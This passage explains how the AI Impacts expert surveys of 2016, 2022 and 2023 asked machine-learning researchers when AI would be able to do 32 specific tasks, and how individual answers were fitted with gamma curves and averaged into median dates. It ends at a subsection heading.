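# When AI researchers expected AI to do specific tasks: the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

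## Which surveys asked AI researchers about specific tasks?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues estimate when AI will reach various levels of ability. AI Impacts, a research organization that Katja Grace co-founded, leads the series. Some questions are about AI as a whole or entire occupations, but many more are about specific tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech in a noisy room or writing a novel good enough for the New York Times best-seller list.

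The most frequently quoted task result comes from the October 2023 survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that researchers gave several tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028. These tasks included building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a large language model, which means training an existing text model further so that it scores better on a chosen measure.

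The 2028 forecast for building a payment site is based on an average of respondents' probabilities. Each respondent gave three points on a timeline for the task, the survey team fitted a curve to those points, and the average of all the curves reached 50% by 2028. This does not mean that half of the researchers expected AI to build payment sites by then. The forecast also leaves up to a 50% chance that AI gains the ability later, so a failure to build such a site in 2028 would not by itself prove the forecast wrong. The figure did not come from a quantitative model. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and they offer the answers as one piece of evidence among several.

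### What the questions meant by "feasible"

A task item, which the papers also call a milestone, is a survey question about when AI will be able to do one described task. All the task items share one definition of "feasible". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible when at least one of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. Respondents were instructed to ignore whether any lab would make that choice.

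The dates are therefore about ability, not adoption. If a leading lab could build a robot that folds laundry as well as a shop employee, the task is feasible even if the lab sees no money in it. The robot doesn't have to be on sale, and ordinary businesses don't have to be able to afford it. A lab also has up to a year to do the work, so a task that becomes feasible in December 2028 might have no working demonstration until late 2029. This makes the forecasts harder to check than they look. A successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible, and perhaps was some months earlier, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the task isn't feasible, since it may just mean that nobody with enough resources tried.

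The standard of performance differs from task to task. An AI must fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. A two-legged robot must beat the fastest human runners in a five-kilometer race through city streets. A high-school history essay must earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. Short chart labels such as "fold laundry" and "5km city race" leave out these differences.

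The same surveys included two broader questions, whose definitions differ from those of the task items. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can outdo people at every task, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Unlike the general definition of a feasible task, both definitions require machines to be cheaper than human workers. Both also exclude work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service. Like the task items, both concern feasibility.

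Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) explain in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that they adapted the HLMI wording from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The newer wording is more demanding, because it covers every task and requires machines to do better than people. Respondents who were asked the FAOL question first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and finally for all occupations together, which was the FAOL question itself.

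### Who ran the surveys, and whom they asked

Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They ran it, they said, because policymakers need to prepare for the effects of AI, and expert predictions add to the evidence from trends in computing hardware or test scores. Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the experts' reliability could be tested over time, because respondents expected AI to do many of the tasks within ten years. A forecast of HLMI several decades away can't be checked in time to be useful.

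Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun repeated the survey in 2022, and a larger team from AI Impacts, the University of Bonn and Oxford repeated it in 2023. The figures below for the first survey come from the 2018 paper. Those for the two later surveys come from the 2025 paper and two AI Impacts web pages, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The one exception is the number of answers per task item in 2022, which is an estimate.

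| | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field dates | May 3 to June 28 | June 12 to August 3 | October 5 to 24 |
| Venues sampled | NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML, authors of 2015 | NeurIPS and ICML, a random half of the authors of 2021 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, authors of 2022 |
| Number invited | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
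| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Task items | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| Answers per task item | 24 to 52 | about 100 (estimate) | about 250 |

NeurIPS and ICML are two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey added three conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and one journal, JMLR. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI than machine learning alone, so the 2023 group of respondents was somewhat different as well as larger. In 2022 the team invited only half of the eligible authors because it was sharing the address list with another survey.

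The change of venues seems to have made little difference for most tasks. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. For 30 of the 32 older tasks, the two groups' 50% dates were within seven months of each other. The exceptions were telephone banking (about 1.3 years apart) and beating professional testers at all Atari games (about 4.5 years apart).

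With response rates of 15% to 21%, the people who answered could differ considerably from those who did not. Such rates are not unusual, though. The 2025 paper cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. The 2023 rate excludes 1,607 emails that bounced or failed, and including them lowers it to just under 14%.

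The 2023 team paid respondents to encourage more people to answer. It first offered $50 to one pilot group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to reduce self-selection by people with strong opinions about AI risk. In 2023, 95% of respondents who started the survey reached the end, compared with 73% in 2022.

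The organizers also checked how respondents differed from people who did not reply. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations on average than a random sample of nonrespondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent fewer years in the field. In 2023, authors with 1,000 or more citations were also less likely to respond, at 69% of the base rate. Women and people working in industry were underrepresented too. People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, and respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, so a fuller sample might have produced somewhat earlier dates. Citation counts did not predict HLMI forecasts in either wave. These checks used only dates for HLMI, though it is a reasonable guess that the results also apply to tasks such as laundry and pop songs.

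Funding is another possible source of bias. Open Philanthropy supported the first and third waves, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also paid for the third. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The concern applies more to the survey's questions about human extinction than to its task items, because it is hard to see what a funder would gain from an early date for a task like playing Angry Birds.

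### Four tasks each

Each respondent received only four of the task questions, chosen at random, along with a random selection of the other questions. This kept the survey short (about 12 minutes in 2016 and 16 in 2023). Time's profile *Katja Grace* describes more than 2,700 researchers being asked about 39 tasks, but that is the total across the group, and no single researcher was asked about all 39.

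If all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey had answered four questions each, spread over 39 tasks, each task would have averaged about 285 answers. Grace and colleagues report about 250 because some people stopped early or gave unusable answers. The 2016 survey used the same design but collected far fewer answers per task. The counts in the 2018 paper add up to 1,200 answers over 32 tasks, an average of 37.5 per task. StarCraft II had 24 answers, the best-selling novel 27 and laundry 30. The task with the most answers, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, had 52.

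The appendix to the 2025 paper allows a rough estimate of how many answers each task received in 2022. Respondents gave 5,218 answers to timing questions of all kinds, and the team discarded 219 of these as illogical, incomplete or not numerical. Another 461 were about HLMI, and about 1,200 came from the sequence on occupations. That leaves some 3,300 answers for 32 tasks, or slightly more than 100 each. The same method gives about 258 for 2023, close to the published figure, so it is probably not far off. A cruder calculation for 2022, multiplying 738 people by four tasks and dividing by 32, gives 92. The difference may come from people who had already taken part in 2016 or in a related survey of 2019, because the organizers gave them slightly longer questionnaires and repeated the questions they had seen before.

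Respondents were assigned tasks at random, so the 30 people who gave dates for laundry in 2016 were not selected for their views on robots, and Grace is right to call such a group an unbiased sample of all the respondents. But their answers are still subject to sampling error, which, other things being equal, shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. A typical task date from 2016 therefore has about two and a half times as much sampling error as one from 2023. A shift of a year or two in a single task between those surveys could be due to chance, but a shift in the same direction across most of the tasks is harder to explain that way.

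### Thirty-two tasks in every wave, seven only in 2023

Thirty-two tasks appeared in all three surveys. The organizers kept these tasks even if they thought AI had already achieved them by 2022 or 2023. They made small edits to keep the descriptions accurate but did not change the tasks themselves. For example, the 2016 item on Atari games mentioned some that "have posed problems" for a well-known game-playing system, and the organizers changed this to "initially posed problems" in the later surveys.

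The 2016 questionnaire asked about 32 tasks, although Grace and colleagues refer in the 2025 paper to "the 18 tasks asked in 2016". The main chart in the 2018 paper showed 18 tasks, which its authors chose because they could describe them accurately with a short label. The full table in that paper has a date for each of the 32.

The other seven tasks, including the payment website and the fine-tuning of a language model, first appeared in 2023. The most quoted task forecasts in the series therefore have no counterpart in 2016 or 2022, so only the 32 older tasks can show whether researchers' expectations changed.

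This comparison leaves out two related surveys. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again and also asked about near-term tasks, as they report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They reworded many of the questions, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a fourth ESPAI wave, from 2024.

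## How do individual answers become a median date?

In 2016, the median date for AI to fold laundry was 5.6 years away. The survey team got this figure by fitting curves to the answers of the 30 people who responded to the question and averaging those curves, so it may not match any one person's answer. The team used the same basic procedure in 2022 and 2023.

### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

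Each of a respondent's three points pairs a number of years with the probability that the task will be feasible by then, such as "10 years, 90%". To fill in the probabilities between and beyond the three points, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. The probability that a task becomes feasible within $t$ years is

$$F(t; k, \theta) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\, dx$$

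The constant $\Gamma(k)$ makes the curve level off at 100%. The other two letters are the parameters that differ from one respondent to the next:

- The scale, $\theta$, stretches or squeezes the timeline. Doubling it doubles the time to any given probability.
- The shape, $k$, controls how the probability is spread over time. With $k = 1$ the curve is exponential, so a task that is still out of reach has the same chance of becoming feasible in every coming year. A larger $k$ keeps the probability low at first and then makes it climb steeply, which suits someone who is fairly sure that a task is about ten years off. With $k$ below 1, much of the probability comes early and the rest trails far into the future.

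The average waiting time is $k\theta$. For a respondent with the points $(t_1, p_1)$, $(t_2, p_2)$ and $(t_3, p_3)$, the team chose the parameters by least squares, which means making this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \left( p_i - F(t_i; k, \theta) \right)^2$$

Suppose someone expects a 10% chance that AI can fold laundry within 2 years, a 50% chance within 5.5 years and a 90% chance within 10 years. These were the median answers of the 2016 respondents who gave a number of years for each probability for laundry. A gamma curve with $k = 3$ and $\theta = 2$ gives 8%, 52% and 88% at those times, which is about as close as any gamma curve can get.

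Some fits are much worse, because a curve with two parameters can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the 2023 fits and found that more than 15% were extremely poor. In these cases the fitted curve tended to match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it above 99.9%. In least squares this counts as a small miss of ten percentage points, but the chance of a longer wait falls from one in ten to less than one in a thousand. In the examples Adamczewski shows, the worst-fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% point, which is reassuring for median dates.

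A gamma curve also starts at 0% on the day of the survey, so it can't represent a belief that AI can already do the task. This limitation matters more in the later surveys.

### Averaging the curves

The aggregate forecast is the plain average of the $n$ respondents' curves at each point in time, and the horizon is the time $T$ at which it reaches one half:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j(t), \qquad \bar{F}(T) = 0.5$$

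Adding $T$ to the survey date gives the median date. AI Impacts calls the averaged curve an "equal mixture" because it is the forecast you would get by picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's curve. Each respondent has the same weight, however confident or well informed.

The word "median" is easy to misread here. It refers to the 50% point of the averaged curve, which usually differs from the answer of the median respondent. A made-up example with three respondents shows the difference. Their curves are exponential, the simplest kind of gamma curve, and reach 50% after 2, 4 and 30 years. An exponential curve with median $m$ has the formula $F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$, which gives these probabilities:

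| Years from the survey | Respondent A (median 2) | Respondent B (median 4) | Respondent C (median 30) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 5% | 28% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 9% | 45% |
| 4.9 | 82% | 57% | 11% | 50% |
| 12 | 98% | 88% | 24% | 70% |
| 30 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 4.9 years. The median of the three medians is 4 years, and their mean is 12 years, when the averaged curve is at 70%.

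The published method is much less sensitive to a single very late answer than a mean of dates would be. If respondent C's median were 300 years instead of 30, the mean of the medians would rise from 12 years to 102, while the 50% point of the averaged curve would move only from 4.9 to 5.7 years. Even if C thought the task would never be feasible, the 50% point would be 5.8 years. One respondent can lower the average only so far, because a probability can't fall below zero. But if two of the three respondents said "never", the averaged curve would level off at 33%, so there would be no median date.

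### Two ways of asking the same question

The survey team randomly assigned half of the respondents to a fixed-probabilities framing and half to a fixed-years framing, which each person kept for the whole questionnaire. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

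Sources differ on the middle year used in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues write in the appendix to the 2018 paper that they asked about 10, 25 and 50 years. But the questionnaire, which survives as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, has 10, 20 and 50 years for every task and occupation, as do AI Impacts' results for that year, so the "25" is almost certainly a mistake in the appendix. The HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40 years because of a typo, which the team kept in later waves so that the answers would stay comparable.

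A perfectly consistent forecaster would give the same curve under either framing, but the respondents as a group did not. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-years group put HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. Their *2022 AI expert survey results* gives horizons of 46 and 29 years, so the gap was 17 years in both surveys. Respondents were assigned a framing at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

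The two papers break down their fitted HLMI forecasts by framing, but not their task dates. For 2016, AI Impacts published the median raw answers to all 32 task items under both framings, which allow a rough comparison. The fixed-years group's answers reached 50% later than the other group's on 18 tasks and earlier on three (transcribing speech, assembling LEGO and imitating a particular singer). The two groups agreed on six tasks, and it is unclear from the answers which group was later on the other five.

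The gap is clearer at high probabilities. The table shows five of the tasks and the horizon that Grace and colleagues published for each in 2018, after combining the framings.

| Task (2016) | Fixed probabilities: years to 50% | Fixed probabilities: years to 90% | Fixed years: chance within 10 years | Fixed years: chance within 20 years | Published horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 95% | 5.6 |
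| Telephone banking | 6 | 10 | 40% | 75% | 8.2 |
| High-school history essay | 7 | 15 | 25% | 50% | 9.6 |
| Go, with as few practice games as a human | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% | 25% | 17.6 |
| Transcribe speech | 10 | 20 | 65% | 95% | 7.8 |

The typical respondent in one group gave AI a 90% chance of succeeding at telephone banking within ten years, while the typical respondent in the other group gave it 40%. The published horizon of 17.6 years for Go combines the answers of a group whose median was 8.5 years and a group that saw only a 25% chance within 20 years. Each group averaged only about 19 people per task, so the figures for any one task are noisy, but the difference between the groups generally runs in the same direction as it does for HLMI.

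Similar differences appear in earlier forecasting research, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This is reasonable, but it means that a published date depends partly on the decision to split the sample evenly. Most task dates would probably have been earlier with only the fixed-probabilities framing. Comparisons between waves are safer because every wave used both framings in about the same proportions.

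The fixed-years framing has another weakness for tasks that respondents expect soon. Its earliest question is about the chance within ten years, so the shape of the gamma curve determines the probabilities for earlier years. Suppose a respondent gives a 90% chance within 10 years, 99% within 20 and 100% within 50. An exponential curve fits these answers almost exactly, and its median is 3 years. If the middle answer were 99.9% instead, a gamma curve with $k = 4$ would fit almost exactly, and its median would be 5.5 years. Few people can tell a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance, yet the difference moves the median by two and a half years. Short horizons are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest, at least for the half of the sample that answered in this form.

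### What the bands on the charts show

The charts of task dates in the 2018 and 2025 papers have horizontal bands around the median dates. Each band runs from the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. Grace and colleagues say in their captions that the bands show the respondents' uncertainty about the future, not estimation error, though a reader used to error bars could easily assume otherwise.

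In the three-person example, the band would run from 1.7 to 16.3 years. Part of this width comes from each person's uncertainty and part from the disagreement between them, and readers can't tell from the band alone how much comes from each. Surveying 3,000 people with the same mix of views would produce an equally wide band, because the averaged curve would be the same.

Sampling error is how much the averaged curve might have differed if other researchers had answered. It does shrink with more answers. The 2016 team estimated it by bootstrapping. They drew respondents at random from their own sample, with repeats allowed, recalculated the averaged curve, and did this 10,000 times. The range that contains 95% of the recalculated curves is a 95% confidence interval. The papers plot these intervals for HLMI, but the task charts show only the 25% to 75% bands, so an estimate based on 24 answers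 can look as precise as one based on 250.

Neither kind of interval shows directly how much the respondents disagree. Adamczewski recommends shading the area that contains the middle half of the individual curves, and did this for the questions about automating all tasks or all occupations. A quarter of the curves were below a 1% chance of such automation by 2048, and another quarter were above 60%. An area wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart, whereas the 95% confidence interval for the average is a narrow strip. Some of the spread between curves comes from differences in how the questions were framed, so it overstates how much the researchers would disagree if they had all answered the same question.

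### Removing and correcting answers

Before fitting any curves, the team removed answers that it could not use. In 2023 it started with 17,793 answers to timing questions, including those about HLMI and occupations, and dropped about 1,360 of them, or 7.6%, compared with about 4% in 2022. Grace and colleagues give these counts for 2023:

| Reason for removal | Answers removed |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | 568 |
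| Probabilities that fell over time | 555 |
| Probabilities that added up to 100%, from someone whose probabilities fell elsewhere | 117 |
| No numeric year | 95 |
| No numeric probability | 21 |

Falling probabilities must be errors because the questions are cumulative. If a task has a 60% chance of being feasible within 10 years, its chance within 20 years must be at least 60%. Some people's answers added up to 100%, which suggests they made this error by splitting 100% between three periods, for example 60% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 10% after that.

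Removing such answers could make the fixed-years dates slightly too late. Someone who misread the question and expected a task soon might write 60, 30, 10, which the team would catch and remove. Someone who made the same mistake but expected a long wait might write 10, 30, 60, which looks valid because the numbers rise. That answer would stay in unless the person's other answers revealed the mistake. The third rule in the table catches some of these cases. Grace and colleagues don't discuss this possible bias. It is unlikely to explain much of the framing effect, since only about 3% of all answers had falling probabilities.

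The team corrected other answers instead of removing them. If someone wrote "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, the team converted it to 10. In 2022 it replaced answers such as "never" and "infinity" with the latest date any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it replaced them with 100,000,000 years. The exact replacement makes little difference, because any enormous number leaves a respondent's curve close to zero throughout the period that matters. Grace and colleagues confirm that their results were insensitive to the choice.

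Averaging the dates themselves would not have produced a useful figure. Adamczewski calculated that the mean answer in the 2023 survey for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median answer was 70 years.

Small changes in processing can still move a published date. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's median date for HLMI as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning. A one-year revision hardly matters for a forecast 37 years ahead, but for a task expected in five years it would be as large as many of the changes between surveys.

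### Which choices change the result

Adamczewski's reanalysis tested the main steps of the procedure on the 2023 data, using new code that AI Impacts plans to adopt for future surveys. To address the poor fits, Adamczewski first replaced least squares with log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. This improved the worst fits but hardly changed the aggregate forecast. Replacing the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points also barely changed the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski could not fully explain why, but suggests that the gamma curve is acceptable for most respondents, so the bad fits have little influence on the average.

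The method of combining the curves mattered far more. Adamczewski compared the mean of the respondents' probabilities in each year, which is the published method, with their median. In every case the median was lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones, so it gave a more confident forecast, with the probability concentrated in fewer years. The three-person example shows the later part of this pattern. The mean curve takes 23 years to reach 80% because respondent C's low probabilities pull it down, while the median curve, which is respondent B's, takes about nine. The two curves reach 20% at nearly the same time, after 1.3 years.

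Whether the mean or the median is better depends on what the aggregate is for. A mean takes account of the minority, so it suits someone who thinks that any of the respondents might be right. But Adamczewski found that the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so their mean is a probability that few respondents would accept. A median resists outliers but ignores how extreme they are. Adamczewski preferred the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years, but expressed "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

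Another option is to average the odds geometrically, which gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric figure falls to about 1%. This method fails on the raw survey data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero. Adamczewski could apply it only after capping extreme answers, and found that the published method roughly matches geometric averaging with caps at about 10% and 90%. The published method therefore gives little weight to the difference between a forecaster who is fairly sure and one who is almost certain.

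Adamczewski's comparisons cover HLMI, FAOL and four occupations, but not the task items. The lesson about curve fitting probably also applies to tasks with horizons of ten years or more. It is less certain for the shortest horizons, where the fixed-years answers give little information about the first decade and the rest depends on the choice of curve. The choice between mean and median should matter most for tasks on which a minority gave very late dates, because those answers make the published date later than the typical respondent's.

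## What were the 32 repeated tasks, and what date did each survey give?

In 2016, the aggregate forecasts put a 50% chance on AI beating the best human players at Angry Birds within 3 years, and on AI routinely producing publishable mathematics within about 43 years. The forecasts for the other 30 repeated tasks fall between these two. The papers' charts label each task in a few words, but respondents read full descriptions, some a paragraph long. The details in these descriptions often determine how hard a task is. AI Impacts published the 2016 descriptions in full.

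### What each task requires

Nine of the tasks involve language or speech. Three of these are translation tasks, which differ mainly in how much material the AI can learn from. In the first, it must translate most types of text in most popular languages about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. In the second, it must translate speech in a new language that it has learned only from subtitled films, though it may also use the normal training data for other languages. In the third and most difficult, it must translate a text in a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, learning from a single bilingual document like the Rosetta Stone. The 2016 horizons for the three tasks are 8, 10 and 16.6 years, respectively.

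For transcription, AI must do as well as a typical person at transcribing speech in a variety of accents in a noisy place. The standard for reading aloud is higher, because an expert listener must be unable to tell the AI's recording from a voice actor's. A telephone banking system must serve customers as well as human operators do, including with one-off requests such as ordering a replacement card, without annoying customers more than the operators would.

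The last three language tasks are to answer different kinds of factual questions. The first kind, such as how many lizard species live in Great Britain, has a short answer that is easy to find with Google. The second kind, such as why the lights dim when someone turns on a microwave, is just as easy to look up but needs an explanation. For both kinds, the AI must do better than an expert on the topic who has internet access. The third kind, such as "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?", has no definite correct answer, and the AI only has to give good answers.

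Three tasks involve images or video. In one, the AI must group pictures of objects into classes absent from its training data. In another, it gets one labeled picture of a new object, such as a platypus, and must then recognize platypuses in nature photos as well as a typical person can. In the third, it must use a short video of a scene to build a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle.

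Seven tasks are games, and in four of them the AI must match or beat the best players in the world:

- It must play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players.
- It must win at least half of its games against the best StarCraft II players, using only a video of the screen.
- It must defeat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played.
- It must play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

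A fifth task is to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without any game-specific knowledge. The other two are to outperform novices on half of the Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, and to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play.

Two of the three robotics tasks are the laundry folding and the five-kilometer race described earlier. The third is to assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using robot hardware that isn't specialized for the job.

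Four of the tasks involve code or mathematics. One is to write Python code for simple algorithms such as a sorting method. Another is for the AI to learn to sort lists itself, including "lists of numbers much larger than in any training set used". This could mean larger numbers or longer lists, and the published labels differ. The label is "Learn to Sort Big Numbers" in the 2018 paper and "Learn to sort long lists" in the 2025 paper. The other two tasks are to prove new theorems and to do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for talented young mathematicians in which the problems have known solutions.

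Four of the tasks are to write a high-school history essay, a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list, a song good enough for the US Top 40, and a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

One of the last two tasks is to explain a machine's moves in any computer game it can play well, in a way that a layman finds concise and complete. The other is to write down the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it. For example, the AI might experiment with a ball in a game engine and arrive at Newton's laws of motion.

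A higher human standard doesn't necessarily mean a later date. The 2016 survey gave a horizon of 3 years for beating the best Angry Birds players and 12.4 years for playing an unfamiliar game as well as a novice, probably because the novice task leaves the AI almost no time to learn. Some task descriptions, including those for LEGO and list sorting, don't mention a human standard.

The 2018 paper does not always keep these standards separate. Its abstract lists translation, with a date of 2024, among the activities in which AI will "outperform humans", but respondents had only considered whether AI could translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person. The caption of the main chart describes every task on it as reaching human expert or professional performance. This is wrong for translation, and also for transcription, where the standard is a typical person.

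### The dates in the three surveys

Grace and colleagues printed a horizon for each of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, but plotted the 2022 and 2023 dates on charts without printing the numbers. The table therefore gives exact figures for 2016 and the limits that the charts and text place on the later dates. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone can recalculate the exact dates with the method described above.

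| Task | Answers in 2016 | 2016 horizon (years) | 2016 median date | 2022 median date, compared with 2023's | 2023 median date | Order in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 39 | 3.0 | 2019 | earlier | by about 2028 | 3 |
| World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 | 2020 | earlier | by about 2028 | 5 |
| Fold laundry | 30 | 5.6 | 2022 | earlier | by about 2033 | 22 |
| StarCraft II from video | 24 | 6.0 | 2022 | earlier | by about 2028 | 13 |
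| Learn to sort lists | 44 | 6.2 | 2022 | earlier | by about 2033 | 21 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 33 | 6.6 | 2023 | earlier | by about 2028 | 16 |
| Short factual questions | 46 | 7.2 | 2023 | later | by about 2028 | 4 |
| Group unseen objects | 29 | 7.4 | 2023 | earlier | by about 2028 | 10 |
| Transcribe speech | 33 | 7.8 | 2024 | later | by about 2028 | 7 |
| Translate text | 42 | 8.0 | 2024 | later | by about 2028 | 9 |
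| Telephone banking | 31 | 8.2 | 2024 | later | by about 2028 | 14 |
| Simple Python code | 36 | 8.2 | 2024 | later | by about 2028 | 1 |
| Assemble LEGO | 35 | 8.4 | 2024 | earlier | by about 2033 | 27 |
| All Atari games | 38 | 8.8 | 2025 | earlier | by about 2033 | 20 |
| Read text aloud | 43 | 9.0 | 2025 | later | by about 2028 | 6 |
| Recognize an object seen once | 32 | 9.4 | 2025 | later | by about 2033 | 19 |
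| High-school history essay | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 | earlier | by about 2028 | 2 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 | later | by about 2028 | 8 |
| Translate speech learned from subtitles | 38 | 10.0 | 2026 | later | by about 2028 | 15 |
| Questions without definite answers | 47 | 10.0 | 2026 | later | by about 2028 | 12 |
| Explain moves in games | 38 | 10.2 | 2026 | later | by about 2033 | 26 |
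| Song in a particular artist's style | 41 | 10.8 | 2027 | later | by about 2028 | 11 |
| Top 40 song | 38 | 11.4 | 2027 | later | by about 2033 | 18 |
| Video from a new angle | 42 | 11.6 | 2028 | unclear | by about 2033 | 17 |
| Five-kilometer race | 28 | 11.8 | 2028 | later | by about 2033 | 29 |
| Random game after ten minutes | 44 | 12.4 | 2028 | later | by about 2033 | 23 |
| Equations of a virtual world | 52 | 14.8 | 2031 | later | 2035 | 31 |
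| Translate a newly discovered language | 35 | 16.6 | 2033 | later | by about 2033 | 25 |
| Go with a human's number of games | 42 | 17.6 | 2034 | later | by about 2033 | 30 |
| Best-selling novel or story | 27 | 33.0 | 2049 | later | by about 2033 | 24 |
| Putnam competition | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 | later | by about 2033 | 28 |
| Publishable theorems | 31 | 43.4 | 2059 | unclear | 2045 | 32 |

The two exact dates in the 2023 columns come from the paper's 2024 preprint, in which Grace and colleagues give horizons of 12 years for the virtual-world equations and 22 for theorems. The other tasks follow the order of the 2023 chart, which evidently runs from soonest to latest. The tasks marked 2028 come before fine-tuning a language model, which had at least a 50% chance by 2028. The rest had at least a 50% chance within ten years. These dates are upper limits, so a task marked 2033 could have a median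 date several years earlier.

The directions in the 2022 column come from a chart on which Grace and colleagues sorted the tasks by how far each date moved between the two surveys. They report that 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later. The order and the counts give the direction for 30 tasks. Of the dates for the other two, the new-angle video and the theorems, one moved earlier and the other later, but the order doesn't show which is which.

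In the same chart, all the tasks except the theorems share an axis marked from 2025 to 2035, so their 2022 dates were probably before 2040. The 2016 dates for the bestseller and the Putnam competition were 2049 and 2050, so both had moved roughly a decade or more earlier by 2022.

A remark in the 2025 paper allows a closer estimate of the 2023 survey's date for writing a bestseller. Grace and colleagues write that respondents expected this 20 years before publishable theorems or the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem. The long-standing problem was dated 2050, which would put the bestseller at about 2030. Counting back from the theorems would give 2025, which looks too early for a task that came 24th out of 32.

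The order of the tasks changed considerably between 2016 and 2023. Folding laundry fell from 3rd to 22nd and assembling LEGO from 13th to 27th, while the history essay rose from 17th to 2nd and simple Python code from a tie for 11th to 1st. Changes in the middle of the order can be misleading because 14 tasks had horizons between 7 and 10 years in 2016. Those tasks had about 38 answers each on average, so a different sample of researchers could easily have moved one by several places.

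The table leaves out the 2019 survey because its question was different. *Forecasting AI Progress* explains that Zhang and colleagues asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which can be years after it becomes feasible. Their fixed-years framing also used 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, and they described some of the tasks differently.

### Four descriptions that are easy to misread

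The exact wording matters most when someone judges whether a forecast came true. Levermore (2023) checked how accurate the researchers had been so far on all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. Four of the descriptions show how easily a short label can mislead.

#### Python code from a specification and examples

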